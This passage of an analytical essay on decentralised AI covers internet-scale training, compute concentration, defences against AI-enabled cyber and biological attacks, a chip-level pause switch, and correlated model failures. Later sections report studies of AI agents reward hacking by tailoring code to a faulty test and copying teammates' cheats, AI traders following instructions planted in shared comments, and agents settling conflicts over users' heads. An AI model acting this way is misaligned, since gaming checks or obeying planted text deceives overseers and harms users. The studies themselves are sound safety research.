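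Covenant AI made the messages smaller as well as rarer. Each site sent only the 64 numbers that had changed most in every block of 4,096, and rounded each to one of four values. This shrank each message by a factor of more than 146. The site kept track of what it had left out and added that to later messages. Sites trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent an average of 70 seconds exchanging results, whereas INTELLECT-1, a model one-seventh the size, had needed more than 8 minutes.

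The table compares these runs with two in data centres. The computation figure for Grok 4 is a speculative estimate by Epoch AI, and the one for Marin is the planned total in Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026). The other figures are based on the usual rule of about six operations per parameter per token.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Who took part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
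| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 14 approved sites |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 3 × 10²³ | Approved sites |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10²³ | At least 70, open to anyone |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 3 × 10²² | 330, open to anyone |
| Marin | 535 billion | 18 trillion | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | One donated cluster |
| Grok 4 | Not published | Not published | 5 × 10²⁶ | xAI |

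On MMLU, a set of four-choice exam questions, Covenant-72B answered 67.1% correctly. Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which was trained in a data centre on nearly twice as much text, scored 65.6%. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7%, and Consilience scored 24.2%, no better than guessing. Covenant-72B was slightly worse than LLaMA-2-70B on some other tests. Its chat version scored 63.9% on school mathematics problems, well below the 79.0% scored by K2, another data-centre model of similar size.

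This is good evidence that training a model over the internet need not ruin it. But LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, and the newsletter issue *ImportAI 449* (2026) describes Covenant-72B as a model one would have been pleased to use in 2023 or 2024. Models trained over the internet were therefore two years or more behind the best models, while open-weight models trained in ordinary data centres were a few months behind.

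Each participant also needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which together cost several hundred thousand dollars to buy, so these were not ordinary people with home computers. Pluralis Research used more ordinary hardware to train Pluralis-8B. *Agora* (2026) reports that 330 contributors, most of them with consumer graphics cards, trained it over 40 days while machines joined and left. Each held only one slice of the model, and nobody ever had all the weights. Buterin's proposal to split a model between countries therefore has a small working precedent.

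Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, suits scattered computers better. The model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that score best. Separate machines can produce these attempts with a slightly outdated copy of the model, so they rarely have to wait for each other. More than 800 machines did this for Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2. But they were improving an existing 32-billion-parameter model, and Prime Intellect trained the larger INTELLECT-3 centrally.

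### Paying strangers for computing power

Volunteers may not give away expensive computing time for long. Covenant-72B ran on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays contributors in its own currency, TAO. If anyone can join a network like this, some people will try to get paid without doing the work, by sending random numbers or copying another contributor's results.

Covenant AI checked contributions with a system called Gauntlet. A validator (a program that scores contributors) applies a participant's update and measures how much the model improves on a small sample of text. It also compares the improvement on the participant's assigned text with the improvement on other text. An honest participant's update should improve the model more on the assigned text, so someone who copied another participant's update gets a negative score. Gauntlet also scales the updates so that one huge update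 cannot outweigh the rest. On average, 24.4 participants submitted work in each round and Gauntlet accepted 16.9 of them.

These checks make cheating harder, but someone still has to run the market and set its rules. Covenant AI left Bittensor in April 2026, a month after publishing its model. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Covenant AI accused Jacob Steeves, a co-founder of Bittensor, of punishing it and of keeping authority over a supposedly decentralised network. TAO fell 15%. The accusation comes from one side of a business dispute, but it shows that open participation does little to settle who controls a network. Covenant-72B also depended on a single company, Cloudflare, which ran the storage that participants used to exchange their updates.

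### How far could internet training scale?

Epoch AI thinks training at the scale of the largest models is technically feasible over the internet, and that the harder problem is finding enough chips. By December 2025, training runs over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while the largest training runs overall were growing about 5-fold a year. The internet runs were still about 1,000 times smaller, but would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued.

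Two older projects suggest how many chips a decentralised network might attract. At its peak, Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, could have done about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, roughly enough to train GPT-4. Bitcoin mining equipment was worth about $30 billion, which would buy a data centre big enough for a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ operations, more than Grok 4 needed. From these examples, Epoch AI estimates that the networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000 and their fast growth could last another three to six years, but it does not expect them to catch up this decade.

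The comparison with Bitcoin is probably too favourable to decentralised AI. Bitcoin pays its miners directly for the computing they do, whereas an AI network has to earn money from a model that competes with better ones. If the model's weights are open, anyone can sell access to it without having paid for the training. Pluralis never gives anyone the full weights, partly to prevent this.

Large companies can use the same techniques. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes training by many people with no central control from training by one firm across several of its own sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sketches a single-firm run spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart and drawing 10 gigawatts, the output of ten large power stations. Better methods for long-distance training may therefore help the largest firms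 as much as their challengers.

If AI trained without a central owner did catch up, governments would lose a convenient way to supervise AI. Officials can find and inspect a giant data centre, but they would struggle to find a training run spread over thousands of small machines. Supporters of decentralisation may welcome this, but it would also make it much harder to enforce the temporary cut in computing power that Buterin is prepared to support.

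### Who has the chips

The largest companies are adding computing power faster than any volunteer network could. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. At that rate, the four companies together would spend the value of Bitcoin's network about every two weeks. The record for computing power in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

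The gap between countries is also wide. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite photographs to study one of China's largest AI data centres, at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. They estimated its power supply from the number and size of its rooftop cooling units, and worked out from Huawei's sales which chips it probably used. They concluded that it had the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much, and would still have about eight times as much if Horinger were at the top of that range.

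Huawei is unlikely to close this gap soon. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead in the fast memory that AI chips need to fall from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. But it also expects Nvidia to get 9 times as much computation as Huawei from each gigabyte by then, up from nearly 3 times. Multiplying the two gives an overall lead of roughly 200-fold in 2026 and about 100-fold in 2028. This affects people far outside China, because Chinese companies make most of the best open-weight models. So far they have kept up despite having much less computation. If they can no longer do so, strong open models could stop being released even without a ban.

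Epoch AI finds that most of the world's AI computing power probably does not go to the five frontier developers with the most resources. The world had the equivalent of about 15.7 million H100 chips by the end of 2025, and OpenAI has the equivalent of about 1.7 million. A government or group of companies that wanted to build a rival model could in principle find the chips, but it would have to rent or buy many of them from the same few cloud companies and outbid existing customers.

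Comparisons of published models also leave out those that developers have not released. Epoch AI's data lists one such model, an "AI co-mathematician" from Google DeepMind. In December 2026 Anthropic posted a solution to the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question in mathematics, and Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported that an internal model had found it. If a company uses a model internally for three months before selling it, an open model that matches it four months after release is seven months behind. Outsiders rarely know how long the internal delay is, so it is hard for them to tell whether any balance of power exists.

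### What is spread out today

Model weights have spread the furthest of the four things that could be decentralised. Thousands of independent parties can hold a model from just behind the frontier, and no company or government could now collect all the copies. Running models is only partly decentralised, because small models run on personal devices but the strongest open ones need rented machines, which a cloud company can refuse to provide.

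Only a few developers still train frontier models. For the ten-developer calculation, the relevant number is closer to the five best-resourced developers than to the thousands of people who own copies of open weights. Those people also run only a few distinct models.

Control over what an AI does depends partly on who holds its weights. Anyone who has them can retrain the model and remove its refusals, which helps criminals as well as everyone else. Users of a closed model can choose only among the options its company allows. Contributors to an internet training run may have even less say. Covenant AI chose the design and data for Covenant-72B, and Gauntlet rejected work that did not follow the assignment. Participants were paid to supply chips, much like contractors, and could leave if they disagreed.

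## Can a world with many AIs defend itself and stop a dangerous one?

A world with many AIs will include some that criminals use and perhaps some that nobody controls. Whether everyone else can stay safe from them depends on the offence-defence balance, which is how easy it is to cause harm with a technology compared with preventing that harm.

Suppose one user in 100,000 wants to cause a disaster. A million users would include ten such people, and if each has a 1% chance of succeeding each year, the world can expect a disaster about once a decade. A billion users would include 10,000 such people. To keep the risk the same, defences would have to cut each one's chance of success to 1 in 100,000 a year.

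Defences can keep up with a growing number of attackers when one fix protects everybody. A software patch takes about as much work to write whether ten people or 10,000 want to exploit the flaw. Progress is much slower when every hospital and water company has to pay for its own protection. Wide access also gives defenders the same AI as attackers, so the outcome depends partly on which side can do more with it.

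### A world without affordable defences

Some technologies might have no practical defence. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom imagines that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. In that world, the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, would have wanted to keep the discovery secret. But he could hardly persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, and anyone he told could pass it on. If a government closed the physics departments, their students would try to guess the reason, and some would succeed. Bostrom expects that many cities would be destroyed even if the authorities confiscated glass and batteries and watched everyone closely. He considers it luck that real nuclear weapons need several kilograms of material that is very hard to make.

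His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, and the world has no reliable way to solve problems that need global cooperation. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP lasting over a decade.

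Bostrom leaves open whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, but he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. A commenter on the forum essay *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* defends him against critics who make him sound more certain. The commenter quotes Bostrom as saying that the strength of the case for surveillance and global governance is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true.

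Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is a serious problem for decentralised AI, which gives more people powerful tools without improving policing or global cooperation. But Bostrom accepts that new technology can remove a vulnerability by making the harm practical to prevent. He and Buterin disagree mainly about how often such technology will arrive in time.

### Buterin's reply

Buterin says an AI could take over the world by hacking our computers, creating a "super-plague", or persuading us to trust it or to distrust each other. He therefore wants better defences in cybersecurity, biology and information, and also in physical security. These defences would work against a human attacker too, so nobody would have to decide in advance which people or AIs are the good ones.

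Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, gives this reply some support. He points out that whether a technology can ruin the world depends partly on what else exists. A virus that devastates one population may not harm another that is already immune, and long-range missiles are less dangerous if someone builds a good missile shield first. But he thinks there may be "dominant" recipes for ruin, which would be extremely hard to defend against whatever else people had built. His most plausible example is a self-replicating machine that is easy to make and hard to stop.

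Buterin told 80,000 Hours that attack can have the advantage in one area without causing disaster, because strong defences elsewhere can compensate. Cannons made castles useless, for example, but he doubts that war as a whole became easier for attackers. Defences elsewhere can help when an attack has to pass through several areas. Someone who needs to hack a laboratory or deceive a supplier to get a virus can be stopped at that step, but secure computers do little to help once the virus is spreading.

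### Cybersecurity

AI has recently become much better at hacking. Researchers measure this on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an AI can attack without hurting anyone. In April 2026 an AI model became the first to complete a range that imitates a small, weakly defended company network. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since built harder ranges, including Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run without human help. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the times and costs.

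| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

One run took just over five hours and cost about $50. AISI had spent five months on the range, and its chief executive said they had expected it to hold for much longer.

The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. AISI had switched off the safeguards meant to stop the public from using the models this way, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Nobody was defending the network. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends that future tests include active defenders, since AI may soon solve every range that lacks them.

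At the median cost of $168, a million dollars would pay for about 6,000 such attacks. The owner of a network could also pay $168 to find the way in before an attacker does. AISI tried something similar on a test version of its own research platform. In two weeks, its staff used several leading models to find and fix real problems, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users.

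Finding a weakness may take both sides the same effort, but the defender then has to fix it and check that the fix does not break anything. Old equipment may have no fix. An attacker can use AI carelessly, but a hospital cannot let its AI experiment on systems that keep patients alive. An official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers, as Martin reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026).

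Even so, the figures looked good for defenders at first. The developers of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, fixed more than a thousand flaws in its core in October. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that officials had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation, though they expected attacks to increase. Three weeks later the NCSC reported a "marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that the agency partly blamed cheap, capable open models, and that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new.

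Open models are already useful for attacking poorly defended targets. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that British and American agencies tested the model and concluded it could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if given a target and network access. It completed an average of 17 steps of the simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models.

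So far, AI has mostly hurt organisations that were slow to fix old problems. This is encouraging for Buterin, because the defences exist. But there are a great many such organisations, which the NCSC blames on years of "tech on the cheap" (NCSC's *Cyber chief*, 2026). The NCSC also warns of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, which suggests that even people who keep their computers up to date could lose their electricity.

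### Biology

The main worry in biology is that AI could teach people with no training to make a dangerous virus. Language models do very well on written biology tests, but laboratory work also takes manual skill. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether the models help novices in a real laboratory.

The participants were 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. They were randomly assigned to have access to AI models and the internet (77 people) or only the internet (76). Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, everyone worked alone on five tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

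Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and got further through 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

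This is the best public evidence on the question, but it does not rule out an important effect. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people finished, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to find. They warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate. Most importantly, the trial ran from June to August 2025, using the models of that time, and models have improved a great deal since then. The result is also weak evidence of how much AI could help a trained biologist.

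Even a small increase in the number of capable attackers would matter if defences were poor, so Buterin wants defences that work against any virus. He is especially hopeful about filtering indoor air, because it needs no advance knowledge of the disease. An outbreak shrinks when each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. Suppose that number, R, starts at 3, that filters halve transmission, and that 60% of people take precautions that prevent 70% of their remaining infections. R then falls to 3 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.7) = 0.87, and the outbreak dies out. But a virus as contagious as measles has an R of at least 12, which the same measures would cut only to about 3.5. Stopping it would also require a vaccine or much stricter precautions.

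Bostrom suggests limiting DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies, which could supply DNA to order so that nobody else needed a synthesis machine. This is much milder than monitoring everyone, and it would leave AI widely available. But it would centralise DNA synthesis, which supporters of decentralisation may not like any better.

### Physical security and information

Defences in the other two areas are harder to test. For physical security, Buterin likes solar panels and batteries, because a town that makes and stores its own electricity can survive the loss of the national grid. Panels and batteries make an attack on infrastructure less damaging, but they do not stop a drone or a missile.

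Against deception, he recommends tools that help people judge claims without giving a central authority the power to decide what is true. One example is Community Notes on the social network X, which shows a correction under a post only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. He also likes prediction markets, where people bet on what will happen and lose money if they are wrong. Both tools depend on claims being public, so they can't correct what an AI tells people one at a time in private conversations. In a large study published in *Science* in December 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Personal AI assistants that check claims for their owners might help, if the owners can trust the assistants.

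### Released weights cannot be recalled

If a company discovers that a closed model can do something dangerous, it can add filters, suspend accounts or withdraw the model, because every request goes through its computers. It can do none of this once it has published the model's weights, because people have copied the file to machines the company does not know about and can run it without permission. The same is true if someone steals the weights. A developer can wait six months and still publish the weights, but cannot take them back after publishing them too early.

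Developers can try to make a model safe before release by leaving dangerous material out of its training data. In October 2026 AISI reported that this worked well in open-weight models of proteins, but that further training by a user might undo it.

Cloud companies could come close to recalling the largest models by refusing to host them. This would stop ordinary users, but not a government or criminal group with its own machines.

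A released model also becomes less dangerous over time if defences keep improving, since its weights stay the same unless someone trains it further. Better tools can help an old model, but they are unlikely to make it as good as a new one. A model that could break into most company networks in 2026 may later be nearly harmless to companies that have fixed every flaw it can find. Fixing flaws would not help against one of Nielsen's dominant recipes, because there would be none to fix.

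### The months before open models catch up

Open models take some months to match closed ones, which gives defenders time to prepare for abilities that everyone will soon have. In hacking, the lag is 4–7 months, so an open model as capable as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, launched in mid-November, would arrive between mid-March and mid-June 2027. The lag could change, as it was 6–10 months in 2025. AISI also cautions that its measurements do not predict whether open models will repeat the latest jumps in ability.

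In that time, developers of widely used software can search their code with the best closed models and fix what they find. AI companies can help by giving these developers access before the public gets it. Everyone else can install the fixes and disconnect whatever doesn't need to be online. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarises the NCSC's December advice as exposing less to the internet and installing patches within hours.

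A lag of a few months is long enough to patch software, but replacing old hospital equipment or fitting better ventilation in a country's schools and offices takes years. This makes the lag much more useful against hackers than against a pandemic. Governments that want to rely on defence against biological threats have to start building it long before an AI model with the dangerous ability exists.

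### Making people pay for harm

Buterin says the most convincing criticism of his 2023 essay was that there may not be enough time to do what the essay proposes. According to this criticism, if superintelligence is only a few years away, people must also slow down the dangerous technology. In 2025 he responded with two remedies, which he described as temporary.

He would first use liability, which lets people who suffer harm sue those responsible. He prefers it to rules about particular kinds of model, which go out of date quickly. A Californian bill, SB-1047, applied mainly to models that cost over $100 million to train, but DeepSeek soon trained a model close to the state of the art for about $6 million. There are four groups of people who could be liable:

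- **Users** decide what the AI actually does. If they have to pay for the damage, they will want AI that keeps checking what they intend, which Buterin compares to "mecha suits for the human mind". They will be less keen on AI that acts by itself.
- **Deployers** offer the AI as a service, and usually have more money than their users.
- **Developers** build the model and have a lot of influence over how safe it is.
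- **Owners of hijacked equipment** run the computers or laboratories that an AI takes over while causing a catastrophe. Making them liable would give almost everyone a reason to improve their security.

Buterin would hold users liable first, partly because companies that fear being sued might spy on their customers or refuse to serve whole countries. But many users are too poor to pay for a catastrophe, and some are anonymous. He replies that the average customer of an AI company does have money to lose, so companies would still have to offer products that don't get their customers sued. He accepts that this is not enough and would also hold deployers and developers liable.

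Companies can also have too few assets for liability to give them enough reason to pay for safety. Suppose that spending $10 million on safety would cut the chance of a $100 billion disaster by one percentage point. This is worth $1 billion to society. But a company with assets of $500 million can lose at most $500 million, so the precaution saves it only $5 million on average, and it has no financial reason to spend the $10 million. Compulsory insurance could help, though no insurer could cover the losses from a disaster that ended civilisation.

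Liability could also make AI less decentralised. A small business that had to pay if a hacker's AI took over its server might move everything to a large cloud company. Developers might stop publishing model weights if they were liable for everything strangers did with them. Buterin tries to avoid this by treating liability as a tax on control, so that developers who keep control of a model owe more than those who give it up. This protects open models, but it also rewards a developer for giving up control of a dangerous one.

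### A pause built into the chips

If liability were not enough, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by about 90–99% for one or two years. This would give people more time at a critical moment, such as if a nearly superintelligent AI started doing things that risked catastrophe. He thinks people could achieve as much in a year of emergency effort as in a hundred years of complacent work.

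At the end of 2025, the world had computing power equal to 15.7 million H100s. A 90% cut would still leave slightly less than OpenAI alone has, and a 99% cut would leave about as much as two data centres like Huawei's at Horinger. Since the computing power of the largest data centre doubles every seven months, a 90% cut is like going back about two years, and a 99% cut about four.

Governments could require companies to register their AI chips and prove where they are. Buterin also describes a more automatic method:

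1. Manufacturers put a secure component in every industrial AI chip. Consumer devices do not get one.
2. Each week the chip needs three new digital signatures to keep working, one from each of three major international bodies. At least one of the bodies must have no military ties.
3. The same signatures work for every chip in the world, so the bodies cannot keep one company's machines running while stopping another's.
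4. If any of the three refuses to sign, all the chips stop.

Inspectors could check random machines for the component. Buterin contrasts this with Aschenbrenner's plan for the United States to win a decisive lead and then make China accept limits. Buterin thinks it is better to limit everyone equally, even though getting them to agree would take a lot of work.

The switch has to be in place years before anyone needs it, because chips already in use do not have the component. If the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year and nobody retired the old ones, it would take more than three years for 90% of all chips to have it, and nearly seven years for 99%. Governments could speed this up by paying owners to replace their chips.

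Requiring all three signatures makes it easy to stop AI, including by mistake. If each body had a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing to sign in any week, for example because of a cyberattack or a political dispute, the chance of an accidental shutdown would be about 14% a year. A country with little AI of its own might also pressure one of the bodies to refuse. If two of the three signatures were enough, accidental shutdowns would be much rarer, but two bodies would have to refuse to sign to stop a dangerous AI.

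A pause would stop good AIs as well as bad ones. If a rogue AI were already breaking into computers, a 90% cut in computing power would also take away most of the AI that defenders were using to find and fix flaws. Buterin assumes that cutting everyone's computing power would help people in a fast contest against a runaway AI. This is plausible if the AI needs huge amounts of computation to keep improving, but less so if it has already copied itself to thousands of ordinary machines.

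### Would the world still be decentralised?

The three bodies could stop industrial AI but could not tell it what to do, choose who uses it or give an ally an advantage, so in this respect they would have much less power than the owner of a single superintelligence. The arrangement is closer to a constitution with three vetoes than to a world government. In Bostrom's terms, it would help the world cooperate on a global problem without closely policing individuals.

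However, somebody would have to choose the three bodies, and whoever controlled one of them could threaten to switch off machines that much of the world's economy relied on. The plan also works only because very few companies can make advanced AI chips. If chip-making were as decentralised as the ownership of open weights, some manufacturers would leave the component out. People can therefore spread AI widely and still keep an emergency switch, but only if chip-making stays centralised.

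The switch would not reach consumer hardware, and Buterin does not want it to. He thinks having to go online every week for a signature would annoy people so much that no one could extend the scheme to laptops. People could therefore keep using their personal AI assistants during a pause. They could also keep training models together over the internet, as the 330 contributors to Pluralis-8B did, and a long pause would give them a strong reason to get better at it.

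Armed forces are a harder problem. Buterin considers them the most likely source of a disaster with superintelligent AI, yet governments usually exempt them from safety laws. A hardware switch would work better than a law, because an army that buys ordinary AI chips would lose the use of them along with everyone else. But a government that controls a chip factory could order a batch without the switch and keep it at a base closed to inspectors. The United States and China, whose armed forces matter most here, are also the countries best able to do this. The pause would bind them only if each could verify the other's compliance, much as nuclear powers have sometimes let each other inspect their missiles.

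Buterin expects that anything possible on a supercomputer will be possible on a laptop about five years later, so even a pause that everyone obeyed would not last long. Its value would depend on whether people used the extra year or two to secure their software, filter their air and prepare vaccines.

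## Do many AI systems check one another or fail together?

Defences against a dangerous AI work only if most other AIs keep doing their jobs. That is less likely if the AIs have the same weaknesses, because one cause can then make several of them fail together, which is called correlated failure. Companies train their models on much of the same text with similar methods, and many products are modified copies of a few base models.

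The earlier figure of one in ten trillion, for ten developers who each have a 5% chance of building a disastrous AI, holds only if they fail independently and one good AI can contain the rest. If 2 of those 5 percentage points came from a flaw that all the AIs share, the risk could not fall below 2% however many developers there were, because the flaw would leave no good AI to contain the others. Adding a second developer would cut the risk from 5% to about 2.1%, and adding eight more would cut it by less than 0.1 percentage points.

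### How similar are the errors of leading models?

Researchers have measured how often AI models get the same questions wrong, though nobody can measure how often AIs cause disasters together. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven model families to judge how one sentence relates to another, and treated the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of φ, the judges are equivalent to k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent votes. Kohli measured a correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 votes. Adding more judges like these would never raise the total above about 2.6. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

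Those models date from 2024 and 2025, but newer ones also fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 problems (5.2%), more than twice the rate predicted from correlations between pairs of models. Chen also found that every model failed on 7.9% of coding problems and 12.7% of open-ended science questions. When every model is wrong, voting or choosing among their answers cannot produce a correct one.

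Some of those problems may have been too hard for any current model. Models giving the same wrong answer is more worrying. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

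People make shared mistakes too. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which programs written separately to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. People with similar training had made similar mistakes on the same hard parts of the task. But AI models' errors seem to be more alike than people's, at least in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three older models on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a typical 0.1–0.3 among human forecasters.

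Buying AI systems from different companies may not help much. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) had seven models make trading decisions in 64 invented situations. They compared the part of each decision not explained by the gap between an asset's price and its true value. More capable pairs of models were more alike in this part, and having the same maker made no significant difference. Chen did find a small difference between makers.

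Ross and colleagues also give a general formula. If N models make errors with variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the variance of their average error is (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ². Adding models shrinks the first term towards zero but leaves the second unchanged. In their data the second term was about half the variance of a single model, so averaging any number of models could reduce the error variance by at most about half.

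They then simulated a market in which copies of one model traded alongside random traders. More AI traders brought the price closer to the true value. But in a market made up entirely of AI traders, pricing errors rose to five to seven times the baseline when all the AIs read the same eight comments claiming that the stated value was 25–30% too high. The comments also included instructions to trade on the lower value, so the result partly shows that the AIs follow bad instructions. Still, the shared input is realistic, because real trading systems also read the same news.

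People can try to choose models that differ. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared the writing of 38 models by measuring how much space a compression program saved when it compressed two models' answers together. Pairs whose writing shared less structure were less likely to share wrong answers. Groups of five models chosen for this diversity gave about a tenth fewer wrong majority answers than groups of similar ability. This is a useful gain from a test that takes little computing, but most of the shared errors remain.

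These results most weaken the case for having AIs check each other's work, because the reviewing AI is likely to miss the same mistakes that the first AI missed. They are weaker evidence of whether AIs would misbehave together, since a model can make the same mistakes as its rivals in mathematics and still respond differently to a chance to cheat.

### How cheating spreads

AIs can also pick up bad behaviour from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting a fault in the scoring instead of doing the task properly. Vaid registered the design and predictions of each experiment in advance.

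Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. Agents had instructions not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Honest agents submitted correct code or reported the fault, while agents that cheated wrote code that gave the wrong answer whenever the faulty test required it.

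| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work in the team's shared record | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat in the record, marked "accepted" | 94% |
| A cheat in the record after an AI reviewer had judged it | 34% |
| In a network, with no cheating neighbour | 2% |
| In a network, with at least one cheating neighbour | 44% |

In one experiment, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, when no teammate had yet submitted work that could serve as an example. Vaid traced this to a sentence telling agents that code would count as accepted if it passed the visible tests. When agents working alone saw that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who did not see it.

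Catching the cheat did not stop cheating from spreading. The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw it cheated. Vaid says cheating probably spreads because agents take an "accepted" label as permission and because the code shows them a method that works. Rejection removes only the permission. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread.

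Honest agents could help if they spoke up early. After an honest teammate posted a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record did not show whether a cheat had succeeded, compared with 82% when the record already marked the cheat as accepted.

The network experiment placed one cheating agent and 64 honest agents among 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so one cheating agent does not always cause cheating to spread.

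About four-fifths of the agents in the study were copies of one OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This is encouraging for decentralisation because such a model could stop cheating from spreading. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so a buyer cannot assume that one company's models are always safer.

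Vaid did not test networks that mixed different models, but we can roughly estimate how many resistant agents such networks would need to contain cheating. Half of Vaid's network layouts placed the agents on a triangular grid. On such a grid, something that passes only between neighbours can spread far only if more than half of the positions can catch it. If models that never copied cheating held more than half of the positions, chosen at random, cheating would probably stay in small pockets. This protection would fail if every agent read the same record.

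### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Groups of agents can cause harm even when each agent works as designed. Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, notes that a 2025 report by Lewis Hammond and more than forty co-authors distinguishes three kinds of failure: miscoordination, conflict and collusion.

Miscoordination occurs when agents with compatible goals fail to work together. In August 2026 Anthropic published several experiments on interacting agents, including one in which 45 agents had a forum for organising their work. A reader's summary, *Notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, concludes that agents do much better when they can divide a job into separate parts. They are good at handing work to assistants, but they do not treat other agents as peers with their own goals or form a clear hierarchy.

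Conflict occurs when agents have incompatible goals. skybrian-links' *Patterns and problems in multiagent systems* quotes Anthropic's description of an experiment in which three copies of one model each had four hours to rewrite the same program in a different language. At first, none of them knew about the others. According to *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), the agents made peace but their users still lost out. The three instructions contradicted one another, so someone had to decide which user would get their way. People would probably want to make that decision themselves, but agents that reach a truce can make it for them without anyone noticing a dispute.

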